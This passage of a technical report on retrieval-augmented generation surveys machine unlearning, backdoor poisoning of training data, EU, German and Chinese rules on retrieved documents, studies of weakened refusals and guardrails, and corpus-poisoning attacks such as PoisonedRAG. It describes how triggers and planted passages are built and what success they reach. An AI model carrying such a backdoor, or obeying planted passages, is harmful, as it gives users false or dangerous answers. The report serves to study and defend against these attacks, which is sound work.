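Removing a text from the weights is a different kind of problem. The certain method is to train the model again without it, which for a large model means repeating the whole of pre-training. Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the same result more cheaply. Given the weights θ and a text d, an unlearning procedure U should produce weights that behave like those of a model that never received d:

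U(θ, d) ≈ A(T without d)

It is hard to check whether the two sides match, because the right-hand side is what the developer wants to avoid computing. Testers can ask the altered model about the text, but even if a thousand prompts reveal nothing, the next one might. DSK considers the problem of how to fulfil people's rights to correction and deletion largely unsolved for language models, and notes that adding retrieval doesn't change this.

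The two kinds of removal also don't substitute for each other. If revision C was on the public web when the developer gathered training data, the model may have learned its torque value of 45 N·m. The assistant might then still give that value after the company deleted the manual from its collection, if the search found nothing better.

### Poisoned documents in training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in training data matters much more than their share of it. Until then, researchers had usually described poisoning in terms of percentages. If an attacker had to control 0.1 percent of the training text, for example, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would soon need to control an unrealistic amount.

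Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

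To measure the effect, they used perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ_j ln p(x_j | x_1 … x_(j−1)))

Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

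The largest models, with 13 billion weights, trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million. The 250 documents therefore made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest. The extra clean text did not protect the larger models, and Souly and colleagues suggest this is because larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution.

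The pattern held for other attacks. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

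Further training on clean text is one possible way to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the models that switched languages for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They tried only three mixtures, too few to explain the differences, but the slow decline suggests that a developer can't rely on ordinary training to remove a backdoor quickly.

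Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and the behaviors they tested, producing gibberish and changing languages, are simpler than, for example, giving a wrong dose for one drug. Their largest model was also small by current standards. Two later papers report that larger models were easier to poison within the ranges they tested. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks that made a model issue a fixed command succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-weight model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than a 1.5-billion-weight one, though with only one to four runs for each number of examples. Neither paper covers models as large as those companies now sell.

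An attacker could easily place 250 documents on the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Carlini and colleagues that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 percent of one common training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model. The attacker would still need the developer to collect the documents and fail to filter them out, and would have to wait for the finished model.

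A poisoned passage in a document collection can take effect without waiting for a model to be trained on it, and a single one can be enough if the retriever ranks it among the top k. A large collection offers no more protection than a large training set, since a passage that closely matches a question can outrank ten thousand others as easily as ten. The attacker also needs no trigger, because the user's question retrieves the passage. However, the passage affects only the questions that retrieve it, and deleting it ends the attack.

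DSK mentions that operators can use RAG to counter poisoned training data, but warns that attackers can also poison the document collection. RAG makes sense as a countermeasure against false facts, since a correct passage often overrides what the model learned in training. It wouldn't remove a backdoor, because retrieval doesn't change the weights, and a retrieved passage that happened to contain the trigger might activate it. Souly and colleagues didn't test this. They put the trigger at the end of ordinary prompts, but retrieved passages reach the model as part of the same text.

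### Are retrieved data the safer kind?

Retrieved data have the advantage that people can read, replace and cite them, which is not possible with a value stored in a model's weights. For example, a reviewer can open revision D of a manual and find the torque value, and a technician can follow a citation to the page.

However, a collection that people can read may be too large for anyone to have read in full. Ford and colleagues' collection of AI regulations came to 38,750 passages, and a large manufacturer would have many more. DSK also notes that nobody can tell why a passage received its particular embedding, and it limits its claim about transparency to the prompt. A log can record which text the model received, but not how the model turned that text into an answer. Citations don't reliably show this either, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

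There is better evidence for replacing documents. When Lewis and colleagues exchanged one Wikipedia index for another, most answers changed, but some didn't. An operator who replaces a document therefore has a good chance of changing the answer, but no guarantee.

It is doubtful that retrieved data get less vetting than training data, which is one of three reasons critics can give for considering them more dangerous. The others are that retrieved data change without review and affect outputs at once. Developers train models largely on text from the public web, and people have found problems in training data long after training. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material. A folder of manufacturers' manuals that an engineer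 has approved is much better vetted than that, though a folder to which every employee can add files may not be.

The other two points are stronger, because a developer normally tests a new model before releasing it, and nothing in the design of RAG requires a similar test for a new document. Testing a model can reveal that training has gone wrong, although it can miss a backdoor if no test prompt contains the trigger. The wrong torque of 83 N·m reaches the technician without any test after the clerk enters it. An operator can add a test, however. The pump company could load each new manual into a trial copy of the index and check it there before switching the assistant over. This might delay each manual by a day, which matters little for a routine revision but a lot for an urgent safety notice.

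A single mistake in a document collection is also worrying because retrieval doesn't dilute it as training does. One web page with the wrong torque for a bolt is a tiny part of a training set, and a model is unlikely to learn an obscure value from a single mention. In a document collection, the same page goes directly into the prompt whenever someone asks about that bolt. Souly and colleagues found that dilution gave no protection against their attack, but the attack repeated one distinctive pattern in 250 documents, and 100 weren't enough. They didn't test isolated false facts. An accidental error in one document is probably more dangerous in retrieval than in training, though it is also much easier to fix. A deliberately hidden behaviour is worse in training, because it can apply to any subject and nobody can find it by reading the weights.

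Combining retrieved data with training data can create risks that neither has alone. DSK warns that a model may link personal data from a retrieved document with personal data it learned in training. For example, a personnel file might give an employee's name and department, and the model might add a detail about that person from a news report in its training data. The reader may not be able to tell that the answer draws on both. Checking the document collection would not reveal this problem, because the file itself contains nothing wrong.

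### How the EU's AI Act treats retrieved documents

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for training, validation and testing data sets, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the text as amended by July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, these data sets must suit the system's purpose and represent its conditions of use well enough. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article doesn't mention retrieval or documents that a system reads while in use.

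The European Commission's *Article 3* contains the Act's definitions. Training data are for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", meaning its weights. Validation data are for evaluating a trained system and tuning settings that training doesn't fix, and testing data are for evaluating it independently before release. Input data are data a system receives or acquires and "on the basis of which the system produces an output".

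On this wording, a retrieved passage appears to be input data, though the Act doesn't classify retrieved passages explicitly. The same manual could also fall into more than one category. If the pump company fine-tuned its embedding model on the manuals, they would be training data as well. The questions an engineer uses to choose between k = 3 and k = 5 might count as validation data, because k isn't set by training. A snapshot that testers used to evaluate the system before release could arguably count as testing data, but later snapshots would not.

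The classification matters because the duties for input data are lighter. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data don't have to be complete or free of errors. A superseded manual such as Revision C might therefore meet this requirement, since it is relevant to a question about torque. Other parts of the Act, such as the requirements for risk management and accuracy, could still apply to a system that gives wrong answers because of its documents.

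The Commission's page on Article 10 adds to the uncertainty. According to a summary above the legal text, the requirements apply to all datasets used in high-risk systems, including systems that involve no model training. But under the article itself, if a system's development involves no training, the quality requirements apply only to its testing data. The article prevails because the Commission marks its summaries as not legally binding.

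Standard Intelligence, a private publisher of a compliance guide, considers it an open legal question whether a RAG collection counts as training, validation or testing data, but advises operators to apply Article 10 of the EU AI Act to it anyway. This advice goes further than the text of the Act, but it is a sensible precaution because bad documents lead to bad answers whatever their legal category. It is not evidence of what a court would decide.

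The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 2026, left this question open because it added nothing about retrieval. It moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, which therefore isn't yet binding as of December 2026. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products.

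For the pump assistant, the amendment may matter more than the definitions. It moved the EU's machinery regulation to a list of product laws for which most of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 10, don't apply directly. It also specifies that an AI system used only to assist users, with no bearing on safety, isn't a safety component, while one whose failure would endanger health and safety is. It's hard to argue that a maintenance assistant that gives torque values has no bearing on safety. But even if it counted as a safety component of machinery, Article 10 wouldn't govern its manuals.

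The Act has no rule specific to document collections, but updating one may count as a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that described nightly updates of the manuals in its assessment could argue that each update was planned. That argument would be harder to make for a new kind of document, such as electrical safety procedures added to an assistant assessed only for mechanical work.

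### Guidance from Germany and rules in China

Guidance from the DSK, the conference of German data protection authorities, deals directly with retrieved documents, but only those that contain personal data. It would cover a hospital's patient files but not the torque values in a pump manual. The DSK reasons that retrieval doesn't change the model, so using an unlawfully trained model in a RAG system doesn't make its training lawful. Retrieval can reduce some of the resulting risks, which the operator has to assess case by case.

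DSK asks more of the documents themselves than the AI Act asks of input data. The organisation responsible must regularly check that they are reliable, current and complete, and it shouldn't use documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources. When a system draws on outside sources, the organisation must check that they are lawful to use, suitable and accurate, and DSK considers that web search regularly fails to meet these conditions. These requirements are based on the accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, so a German hospital can't wait until 2027 to meet them.

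China's main rules on data for generative AI services focus on training. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, defines training data as data used directly as input to model training, including later optimisation. It bars providers from collecting training data from a source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. Under the 2024 definition, a document that a system only retrieves would seem to fall outside the rules on training data. But TC260-003 also requires providers to test their services' answers, and a harmful retrieved passage could cause a service to fail those tests even if the 5 percent limit did not apply to its source.

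## How retrieval changes refusals and harmful answers

Retrieved documents can affect whether a model answers a question and what the answer says. During post-training, developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. In several experiments, many models refused such requests less often when the prompt also included a few paragraphs from an encyclopedia, although nobody had tampered with the documents and most of them contained nothing harmful.

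### The first large test

An and colleagues ran the first large test, giving 5,592 harmful questions to the same eleven models they had also tested on harmless questions. The harmful questions covered 16 categories, including malware, misinformation and adult content. For each question, BM25 retrieved five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Every model answered each question with and without the paragraphs, and a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

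Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often when given retrieved documents. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. Its unsafe answers fell into seven of the 16 categories without documents and all 16 with them. Telling the models that they could also use their own knowledge made little difference.

Wikipedia contains some harmful information, so An and colleagues had two models check the retrieved paragraphs. For 5.3 percent of the questions, both models agreed that at least one paragraph was unsafe, and most of these cases involved malware. The share of unsafe answers depended on the paragraphs as follows:

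| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The overall rate for Llama-3-8B is the average of its two rates with documents, weighted by how often each kind occurred:

0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5 ≈ 9.2 percent

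If every question had retrieved only safe paragraphs, the rate of unsafe answers would still have been about 7.9 percent. Removing the unsafe documents would have prevented only about a seventh of the unsafe answers.

Three models in the table did not follow the general pattern. Zephyr-Beta was already so unsafe that safe documents made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe unless the documents were unsafe. Gemma-7B seemed slightly safer with safe documents, but it was bad at using documents. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with paragraphs containing the answers, it declined to answer 22.2 percent of the questions, while every other model declined less than 5 percent. Many of its apparent refusals of harmful questions were therefore probably failures to find relevant text.

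Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and adding more tended to increase the share of unsafe answers. An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. Sometimes the model had put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning an article that rebuts climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases, it had added harmful details learned in training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. They suspect, but did not test, that a request to summarise sources differs so much from the examples in safety training that the model treats it as an ordinary task. The model would then draw on all the information it has, not only the documents, to give a helpful answer.

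These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. The definition of harm would also not suit every system. For instance, it includes unauthorised legal advice, but an operator may want a system that searches statutes to answer legal questions.

### Agents that search for themselves

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied agentic RAG by comparing GPT-4o-mini and four small open models with and without access to Wikipedia or the web. On 200 unsafe prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 percent without retrieval, 68 percent with Wikipedia and 55 percent with one of two web search agents. A version of the same model with its refusal mechanism deliberately disabled refused 6 percent. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell less, from 96 to 85 percent with Wikipedia.

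Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. On a harder set of 250 harmful tasks, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate from 82 to 24 percent for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, and from 91 to 70 percent for one with 27 billion.

Fewer refusals did not always mean much more harm. With Wikipedia, Llama 3.2 3B refused 86 percent of the 200 unsafe prompts, down from 98 percent without it, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the four question sets dealt with stereotypes. One question was whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and answering it with employment statistics isn't obviously worse than refusing.

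Yu and colleagues concluded that the presence of retrieved text affects safety more than its amount or accuracy. In their tests with Llama 3.2 3B, retrieving a single document caused most of the loss of safety. Searching up to four times, with ten documents each time, reduced safety only slightly further. When they improved the search so that its first five results included 49.7 percent of the relevant documents instead of 16.8 percent, the model's answers became no less safe.

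This evidence is weaker than it seems. Search accuracy was measured on a set of factual claims, so it's unclear whether the improved search also found more relevant text for the harmful requests. The agents also had tools and instructions to search, which the plain models lacked, so the loss of safety could have come from those or from the documents.

### Which part of the prompt weakens refusals

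Documents could weaken refusals in at least four ways. They might contain the harmful information, make the prompt longer, introduce the dangerous topic, or put the request in a format that safety training didn't cover. Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench, published in September 2026, to separate some of these causes. They tested each harmful question under four conditions:

- no documents
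- a document that contains the answer
- documents on the same topic that don't contain the answer, usually three
- randomly chosen harmless documents, usually three

The test supplied the documents directly, so a poor retriever couldn't make a model look safe by missing the harmful text. It used 346 questions, spread fairly evenly over 20 categories of harm, and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

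A document containing the answer raised the rate of harmful answers in every model. The increase was typically largest for categories such as explosives, drugs and cyberattacks. Two models, Ministral and Qwen2.5-7B, also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm. This could be a problem for a hospital, whose legitimate documents may include toxic doses.

Random documents gave the safest results overall. The effect of on-topic documents that lacked the answer depended on the model. Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly the same rate of harmful answers as without documents, or a lower one. Phi-4 was slightly more harmful than without documents, and Qwen was clearly more harmful.

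Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a model's answer matched the harmful reference answer. When the document contained the reference answer, the models matched it 41.0 to 90.7 percent of the time. The rates of judged harm were lower, partly because an answer could match the reference without the judges flagging it, for example if it described a historical event.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that the topic had a wider effect. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, each with a real web page for the model to fetch. They rated every page on a scale from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. GPT-4o then scored the answers from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance:

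| Page the model fetched | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On the topic, opposing the act | 2.25 |
| On the topic, enabling the act | 2.91 |

Even pages that opposed the act raised the average score, although the increase was statistically reliable in only five of the eight models. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a piece of war propaganda after fetching a fact-check that debunked it, though the model had refused without the page.

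Nawal and colleagues tested whether the topic was responsible by replacing the words about the harmful subject with neutral ones and keeping the rest of each page, including its warnings. They did this for 50 cases per model in which an opposing page had raised the harm score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of beginning an answer with a typical refusal word was 83 percent without a page, 77 percent with an unrelated page, 18 percent with the original page, and 65 percent with the neutral version. The measure is crude, since words such as "Sorry" and "I" can also begin other kinds of answers, but the differences are large. Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern.

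The two studies seem to disagree about how much on-topic documents matter, perhaps because their instructions differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to answer using only the documents, so a model could reply that the documents didn't contain the answer. Nawal and colleagues asked the model to carry out the request based on the page. Some of their requests were also for text, such as misinformation, that a model can write without finding an answer on the page.

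The studies agree on which models are vulnerable. The score for Qwen2.5-7B, the exception in RAG-Safety-Bench, rose from 1.97 to 2.90 with opposing pages. On-topic documents did not make Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B more harmful in RAG-Safety-Bench, and opposing pages did not reliably change their scores either. The topic therefore seems to matter only for some models, probably because their training differs.

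Prompt length has the least support as an explanation. Unrelated documents also lengthen the prompt, but they did not increase harm in either study. An and colleagues found more unsafe answers with more documents, but the added documents were relevant to the question, so either topic or length could explain the increase.

The best evidence on format comes from agents. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent with descriptions of the tools it could use. It refused 58 percent of them as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent. To find the cause, the researchers took an internal signal that earlier research had linked to refusing and measured how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a stronger signal than a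 randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| Chatbot, lengthened to match the agent's prompt | 0.916 |
| Agent, tools described in a structured data format | 0.740 |
| Agent, same tools described in plain text | 0.885 |

Lengthening the prompt had almost no effect on the signal, but the structured format weakened it considerably. Pan and colleagues suggest that training a model to use tools teaches it to associate this format with taking action. Their result applies most directly to agentic RAG, because a standard RAG prompt has no tool descriptions. The result also makes An and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but none of these studies isolated the effect of a standard RAG template.

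Harmful content in a document clearly has a strong effect, but it can't explain the 7.9 percent of unsafe answers that Llama-3-8B gave with safe documents. Topic and format are better explanations, and both may have contributed. The paragraphs might prompt the model to recall related harmful details, and a template that asks for a summary might make it more likely to answer.

### Refusing and not finding the answer

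A model can decline a harmful question because the question is harmful or because the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Phi-4 was asked about a method of causing fatal accidents. Without documents, it declined because the subject was harmful. With documents about gardening, it replied that they didn't mention the subject. Neither answer is harmful, but the second gives no reason to expect the model to refuse if the collection did contain the information.

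Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to classify the reasons for refusals. Refusals for lack of information were generally more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones. This partly explains why random documents gave the safest results. As with harmless questions, unrelated documents make a test too easy, so an acceptance test also needs documents that contain the harmful answers.

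Refusals can also be overcounted. Two people checked 100 of the model's classifications, and each agreed with about 85 percent of them. Nearly all the disagreements involved answers that the people did not consider refusals. A model answering a question might begin by apologising that it had no relevant documents and then give an informative answer from memory. Software that looks only for an opening apology would count that answer as a refusal.

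### How reliable the automated judges are

Thousands of answers are too many to check by hand, so all these studies relied on language models as judges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and counted an answer as harmful if at least two flagged it. They measured the agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of answers on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags an answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, and ShieldGemma's kappa with each of them was just under 0.5.

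The actual flagging rates show what the lower figure means. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1 percent of the answers and ShieldGemma 16.9 percent, so they would agree by chance on

0.141 × 0.169 + 0.859 × 0.831 ≈ 0.74

of the answers, mostly because both would leave them unflagged. A kappa of 0.47 then corresponds to agreement on about 86 percent of the answers. This sounds high, but it implies that both judges flagged about 9 percent of the answers while only one of them flagged another 14 percent. For most of the answers that either judge considered harmful, the other disagreed.

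The judges also differ in which kinds of harm they flag. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2 percent of the answers about fraud, compared with 14.8 percent for LlamaGuard and 16.2 percent for WildGuard. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged about twice as many answers as LlamaGuard. A bank that used only ShieldGemma would miss nearly all the harmful answers about fraud that the other two detect. All three judges showed broadly the same trends, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the absolute rates.

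Retrieved documents can also affect guardrails, the automatic checks on the questions users ask or the answers a system gives. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as guardrails, with and without harmless retrieved documents in the text they received. Adding the documents changed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on harmful questions and 8.4 percent of those on answers. The guardrail went from right to wrong in 72 percent of the changed verdicts on questions, and in 64 percent of the 150 changed verdicts on answers that people examined.

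One document was enough to cause most of these changes. Giving the guardrails more time to reason, or including a warning about the added context in their prompt, helped only a little. An operator can avoid the problem by checking the user's question before the software adds the documents, then checking the answer with only that question.

### Measures that reduce harmful answers

Training has produced the largest measured improvement. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, trained search agents with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that receive higher rewards. An unsafe answer to a harmful request received a reward of −1.5, and a safe one received 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it was. An answer that explained the relevant law or suggested a safe alternative could therefore receive a higher reward than a simple refusal. Safe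 search queries received a smaller reward, and unsafe ones received a penalty. The training also included ordinary factual questions so that the agent would remain useful.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful answers was:

| System | General harmful requests | StrongREJECT requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| Standard RAG | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% |
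| Search agent, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| Search agent trained only for accuracy | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

StrongREJECT is a published set of 313 harmful requests. The disguised requests hide their purpose with tricks such as role-play, and the model complied with most of them even without documents. Standard RAG was more harmful than the untrained search agent, probably because it always adds documents, while the agent can answer without searching.

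SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by more than 90 percent compared with the agent trained only for accuracy, without losing accuracy on harmless questions. Part of the improvement came from searching less, since the agent searched for 21.8 percent of the general harmful requests instead of 72.8 percent. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9 percent of the disguised requests. The same kind of automated judge provided the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect biases in that kind of judge. The disguised test requests also came from the same source as the safety training examples.

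Filtering the documents or queries reduced unsafe answers far less. When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the search results of the agent trained only for accuracy, its rate of unsafe answers to general harmful requests fell from 32.4 to 31.7 percent. Blocking unsafe queries lowered it to 30.5 percent. These small reductions are consistent with the finding that safe documents can also lead to unsafe answers. Nawal and colleagues found that a guardrail flagged only 39.4 percent of the pages that enabled a harmful act. Summarising the pages reduced the increase in the average harm score from 0.86 to 0.58, but the increase was 0.88 when the model received only the most relevant passages.

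Checking the request and the page together worked better. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, it flagged 86.1 percent of the harmful combinations and none of 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, the check flagged only 35.0 percent. This lower rate may not be a failure, since people often have good reasons to summarise a page about a dangerous subject. Filtering the finished answers also removed most of the harmful ones, but its false-positive rate of 21 to 25 percent would be too high for many services.

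The order of the steps makes a smaller difference. Nawal and colleagues had the model fetch the page in response to a harmless instruction, then gave it the harmful request in the next turn. The average harm score fell from 2.66 to 2.44, still well above the 1.80 without a page. The change reduced harm in five of six commercial models but increased it in DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has started work on it by fetching a page.

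Reminders in the prompt are easy to add but unreliable. Yu and colleagues instructed agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. When the agents retrieved from Wikipedia, these instructions raised Gemma3-4B's refusals on the harder set of harmful tasks from 63 to 79 percent, compared with 88 percent without retrieval. But on the set of 200 unsafe prompts, the same instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusals from 85 to 76 percent.

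A separate safety check before the agent acts seems more promising. Pan and colleagues built one that assesses the request using plain-text descriptions of the tools, then gives the agent the original structured descriptions if the request passes. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. A version of the check that kept the structured descriptions was less effective.

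A safety check can also pass its findings to the model that answers the request. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to write a short risk report and placed it before the user's request. The report reduced harmful answers to disguised requests in their tests. These tests did not include retrieved documents, which might distract the answering model from the report or mislead the model that writes it.

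### Tests of newer models

Newer commercial models appear less vulnerable, but few studies have tested them with ordinary documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the harmful questions would have violated the vendors' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues tested six, all of which now have newer successors. Pages that opposed the harmful act raised the average harm score by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

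Two studies from 2026 include more recent models but test other kinds of agents. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) gave models harmful requests that combined text and images. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6 percent of the time without tools, the lowest rate of any model tested, but its rate rose to 18.1 percent when it had access to tools.

*SciHazard* (2026) tested 31 systems on harmful scientific questions. DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7 percent of the questions on its own but only 12.1 percent as part of a research agent. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8 percent, so an operator choosing a model by refusal rate alone would have rejected it, but the answers it gave were the least harmful of any standard language model tested.

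## Tampered documents, hidden instructions and leaks of stored text

The documents in most tests of refusals were ordinary ones that nobody had tampered with. Someone who wants to do harm can also add a document to the collection, or get the system to reveal one it already holds. An attacker might plant a false torque among the pump company's manuals, hide a command to the language model in an email, or simply ask the assistant about a confidential contract. Each of these attacks depends on a different failure:

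| Threat | Step that fails | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False content planted to change an answer | The collection accepts the text, and the retriever ranks it among the top k | A way to add text to a source that the system copies |
| Text that the model treats as an instruction | The language model obeys a passage instead of using it as information | A way to add text and, to steal data, a way to receive it |
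| Stored text disclosed to the wrong person | The retriever returns a passage that the user has no right to read | An account and a question |

How hard it is to add text depends on the collection. If the system copies pages from the web, publishing a page may be enough. If it searches email, anyone who knows an employee's address can add text. Adding text to a private collection of manuals is harder, but an insider could still do it. None of the three attacks requires access to the model's weights.

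### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, identified two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retriever must return it for the question the attacker has in mind, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. For a planted passage p, a question q, a collection C and the attacker's chosen answer a, the conditions are:

p ∈ D_k(q, C ∪ {p})

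G(i, p, q) = a

Here, C ∪ {p} is the collection with the planted passage p added. The first line requires p to be among the k retrieved passages. The second requires the model to answer a when p is the only passage it receives. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a passage that can mislead the model on its own is also likely to mislead it alongside others.

Suppose someone plants a passage that gives 60 N·m for the new bolt. If it ranks fortieth and k is 3, it has no effect on the answer. If a planted passage ranks first but contains only general remarks about bolts, the model has no false value to repeat. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that such a passage can still do harm by pushing genuine evidence out of the top k. If passages like this took all three places, the model would never receive revision D.

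The chance of a successful attack is therefore a product:

P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer | retrieved)

This leaves out the few cases where the model would have given the false answer anyway. Some tests measure only one of the two factors, so their results can look more or less alarming than the product of both would.

### From PoisonedRAG to more realistic tests

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each targeted question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts. In their main test, the attacker couldn't read the collection, query the language model or examine the retriever. The system still gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the targeted questions.

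Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what happens when a collection has more genuine passages about each question. They repeated PoisonedRAG and 12 other attacks, using GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. On the question set that Zou and colleagues had used, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 percent of the time, probably less than before because the language model was different. Zhang and colleagues then added correct passages to the collection in two stages:

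| | Original collection | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages among the five retrieved, on average | 4.8 | 2.4 | about 1 |
| PoisonedRAG succeeded | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK succeeded | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The first row is for PoisonedRAG and follows from the study's retrieval scores. CorruptRAG-AK, a version of an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), aims to make each planted passage more persuasive. It held up better than PoisonedRAG, and on another question set it still succeeded 44 percent of the time in the largest collection.

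Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer. Three of these succeeded 59 to 87 percent of the time with the original collection, but 5 percent or less once the collection contained more correct passages.

These results are reassuring for an encyclopedia, where many pages repeat the same fact, but less so for the pump assistant. In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct passage per question, and a service manual may likewise list a torque value only once.

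Later evidence suggests that PoisonedRAG can work even when planted passages do not outnumber correct ones among those retrieved, contrary to what *Practical Poisoning Attacks* argues. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one or five passages per question and retrieved five. With one planted passage, 60 of 100 answers from Llama-3-8B contained the false claim on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and 64 of 100 did on Natural Questions. With five, the numbers rose to 96 and 92. A model with 70 billion weights did hardly better on HotpotQA, at 57 with one planted passage and 95 with five.

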